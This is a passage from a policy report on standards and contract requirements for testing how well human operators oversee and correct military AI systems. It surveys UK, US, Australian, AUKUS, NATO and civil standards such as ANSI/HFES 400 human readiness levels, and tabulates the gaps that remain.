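The centre's assurance framework consists mostly of templates and guidance. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) lists early versions of the framework's assurance questions and model card. A model card is a short record of a model's purpose, performance, risks and limits. CSIS reports that teams across British defence now use the card. According to Whittaker, the centre's handbook also covers system cards, which describe the risks of the whole system and the environment it works in.

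A system card would be a good place to record the correction rate, the wrongful override rate, the number of operators tested and the software version they used. Adding these entries would take little extra work, because projects already have to document their systems. A contract can require a supplier to deliver a completed card, but without these entries the buyer could receive a complete card and learn nothing about the operators.

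In the United States, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes organising the evidence for a system around explicit claims. A programme could claim, for example, that trained analysts correct at least 60% of the software's errors at night, and attach the trial results. A missing trial would be obvious, but only if someone requires the programme to make that claim. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* found that the core guidance for the Pentagon's software purchasing route includes no document dedicated to human oversight of AI.

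A common definition from CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, would apply to many projects, since the department reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026. But GAO's October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, found that CDAO faces problems with collaboration and staffing in its responsible AI work, so the office may struggle to write a definition soon.

### Australia, AUKUS and the 2026 summit

Australia's Department of Defence released a policy on responsible AI in March 2026, according to 6clicks' *Australia's defence AI policy*. Cyber Daily reports that its controls include training, ongoing assurance and evaluation after operations. The policy gives no detail on how to test military AI, so a buyer could not use it to decide whether a crew had passed a test.

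Australia also works on military AI with Britain and the United States through AUKUS, a security partnership. In a trial in England in April 2023, the three countries retrained AI models during drone flights and exchanged models. Such exchanges make a shared operator test much more useful. If Australian analysts receive a model that British engineers retrained that morning, Britain's trial results come from different operators using an older version. The Australians can compare those results with their own only if both countries count errors the same way.

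The Australian Army Research Centre's *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* is a special issue of the army's journal. The issue's editors, who include Zena Assaad of the Seoul panel, name assurance standards and the division of responsibility between countries as challenges for joint work such as AUKUS.

The 2026 REAIM summit in A Coruña added political support for testing but did not provide a method for it. A test team could cite the summit's outcome document when asking for funding, but the document is not specific enough to use in a contract.

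### Civil standards that defence could borrow

In 2025, IEEE, an international engineers' association, published IEEE 3119, a standard for how public bodies buy AI. It covers the process from defining the problem to monitoring the contract. A ministry could use it to decide when to ask suppliers for evidence about operators, but would need another source for how to measure them.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC address control more directly in their 2024 technical specification TS 8200, which covers the controllability of automated AI systems, including how control passes between the system and a person. That makes it relevant to sudden handovers like the one in van Diggelen and colleagues' motorway example. A buyer could cite the specification and add a time limit for the handover. ISO and IEC have also been drafting guidance on human oversight, numbered 42105.

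The European Defence Agency favours another civil standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, which provides a process for turning ethical values into system requirements. For the drone software, a project could start with the protection of civilians and arrive at a limit on how many civilian vehicles analysts report as military. The project would still have to choose the figure, such as the 2% used earlier.

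Aviation regulators have long experience with crews and automation, so aviation is a natural place to look for standards. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on AI includes objectives for human factors. When the white paper appeared, a joint industry group was also finishing a recommended practice for certifying machine learning in aeronautical products. The first issue of that practice covers only models that learn from labelled examples before use.

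The white paper's review found the same limit in most civil work on trustworthy AI standards. Militaries also need standards for reinforcement learning, and most civil standards are too general to cover defence needs such as frequent updates. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) warns that adversaries and unexpected field conditions can undermine assurance based on testing alone. A civilian test of oversight might check whether a clerk notices a strange output, while a military test also has to check whether an analyst notices that the enemy has disguised a launcher to fool the software.

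### How human readiness levels work

ANSI/HFES 400 is probably the most useful civil standard for planning operator tests. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a US professional body, published it in 2021. It defines nine human readiness levels, which correspond to the nine technology readiness levels that NASA developed and many defence ministries now use to rate a technology's maturity. A technology reaches technology readiness level 7 when a prototype works in an operational environment, even if an expert was operating it. The human readiness levels rate how far the project has prepared the system for its real users.

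| Human readiness level | What the project has completed | Example for the drone software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic research on human abilities and behaviour | Studies of how people spot vehicles from the air |
| 2 | Human-centred concepts and guidelines | Ideas for dividing the search between analyst and software |
| 3 | Requirements for human performance | A target for vehicles found within 20 seconds |
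| 4 | Modelling, tests of parts of the task, comparison of designs | Analysts try two sketched displays |
| 5 | Evaluation of prototypes in simulations of parts of the mission | Analysts check marks on recorded footage |
| 6 | Demonstration of a mature design in a realistic simulation or real setting | Analysts work a simulated shift with radio messages |
| 7 | Tests with representative users in an operational environment | Analysts from ordinary units use it on an exercise |
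| 8 | Tests and approval of the finished system with representative users | Analysts pass the acceptance trial |
| 9 | Successful use in operations, with monitoring of human performance | Reviewers check samples of reports in service |

The two scales are most useful when used together. Suppose the drone software is at technology level 7 but human level 4, meaning that it works on a real drone but analysts have only tried sketches of the display. The programme manager can see from the gap that problems with the display or the division of work may appear late. A contract could make each payment depend on reaching a stated level on both scales.

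A readiness level shows which work a project has done, but the buyer still has to set the required results. A project could claim human readiness level 7 after a trial in which three analysts caught few errors, unless the contract also specified the number of analysts and the share of errors they must correct. Updates are another problem, because the scale tracks a product as it matures, and retrained software may look as mature as before. The contract could suspend the human readiness rating until operators pass a test on the new version.

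### Who should write the standards

Harjani's warning about politics applies to companies as well as governments. The European white paper has 16 named authors, of whom ten work for companies, including Airbus, Thales and MBDA, and only three work for defence ministries. It would be unwise to exclude companies, because they know the technology and will have to meet the standards. But suppliers have a reason to prefer standards that score only the software, since they have more control over that score. The white paper does not show this bias, since it calls for a great deal of human factors work. Still, ministries should have the final say on how to count operators' errors.

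Responsibility can be unclear within a single military too. GAO recommended that CDAO define the roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency of the forum where Pentagon officials are supposed to resolve issues with responsible AI.

Governments also lack a shared vocabulary. Boardman and McNeish list four verbs, five adjectives and nine nouns that people use to describe human control of autonomous weapons. These combine into 180 phrases, from "ensuring meaningful human control" to "preserving sufficient human agency". States have discussed the subject at the United Nations for years without agreeing on a definition. CSIS proposes a common British vocabulary for describing AI systems, including their place in the workflow and how much authority they have. Testers can avoid some of the dispute by counting the errors that operators correct.

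Secrecy is harder to avoid, and militaries often have good reasons for it. If a country published that its analysts catch few errors at night, its enemies would know when to attack. But allies can share a formula without sharing results or footage. Without a shared formula, two countries could report 56% and 80% for the same analysts, the results of the two measures in an earlier example. Allies could also test crews on the same unclassified footage to check that they all apply the formula the same way.

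NATO could set the definitions in a standardisation agreement, which contracts can cite, but Australia is not a member. A global agreement through REAIM would include more countries, but it would probably take longer, and neither the United States nor China endorsed the 2026 text. The AUKUS countries already exchange models and need comparable results, so they may be the best group to start with. They could then offer their definitions to NATO, which would reduce the risk of two competing standards.

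### Which gaps still have no owner

| Effort and who runs it | Output and stage | Measures people and machine together? | Could a contract cite it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control research, NATO group HFM-330 | Example requirements; final report in draft in 2024 | Expects user tests but sets no thresholds | Only the requirements, with criteria added |
| Responsible AI certification, NATO review board | Standard begun in 2023 | Not part of the stated aim | Only a final, available version |
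| Trustworthy AI, European Defence Agency | White paper and annex, 2025 | Recommends it, without a set method | Only the requirements, with numbers added |
| AI Model Arena, UK Defence AI Centre | Test platform, live since March 2026 | No, it scores models | Yes, as a condition of bidding |
| Assurance framework, UK Defence AI Centre | Templates and guidance, in use | No set measure | Yes, as documents to deliver |
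| Responsible AI policy, Australian Department of Defence | Policy, March 2026 | No set measure | Only as general policy |
| AUKUS trials, Australia, UK and US | Joint trials since 2023 | The 2023 trial focused on the machines | No |
| REAIM outcome document, supporting states | Political text, February 2026 | No | No |
| IEEE 3119, IEEE | Published 2025 | No, it covers the buying process | Yes |
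| TS 8200, ISO and IEC | Published 2024 | Partly, through transfer of control | Yes |
| ANSI/HFES 400, Human Factors and Ergonomics Society | Published 2021 | Yes at the higher levels, without set thresholds | Yes |

The NATO group, the European agency and the readiness scale all support counting the operator as part of the system, so this now needs the least new work. NATO's dimensions are also a starting point for calibrated trust, because people who can predict what a system will do can better judge when to rely on it. British and European work on updates could lead to re-testing rules for new models.

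Nobody appears to be working on some other parts, although governments may be doing unpublished work. None of these projects has announced a common formula for the correction rate and the wrongful override rate. None sets a minimum number of operators or explains how to allow for many results from the same few people. None provides a method for tasks without an agreed right answer, such as planning an attack, even though commanders are starting to use AI for them. The re-testing work focuses on changes to the model and omits changes in the crew.
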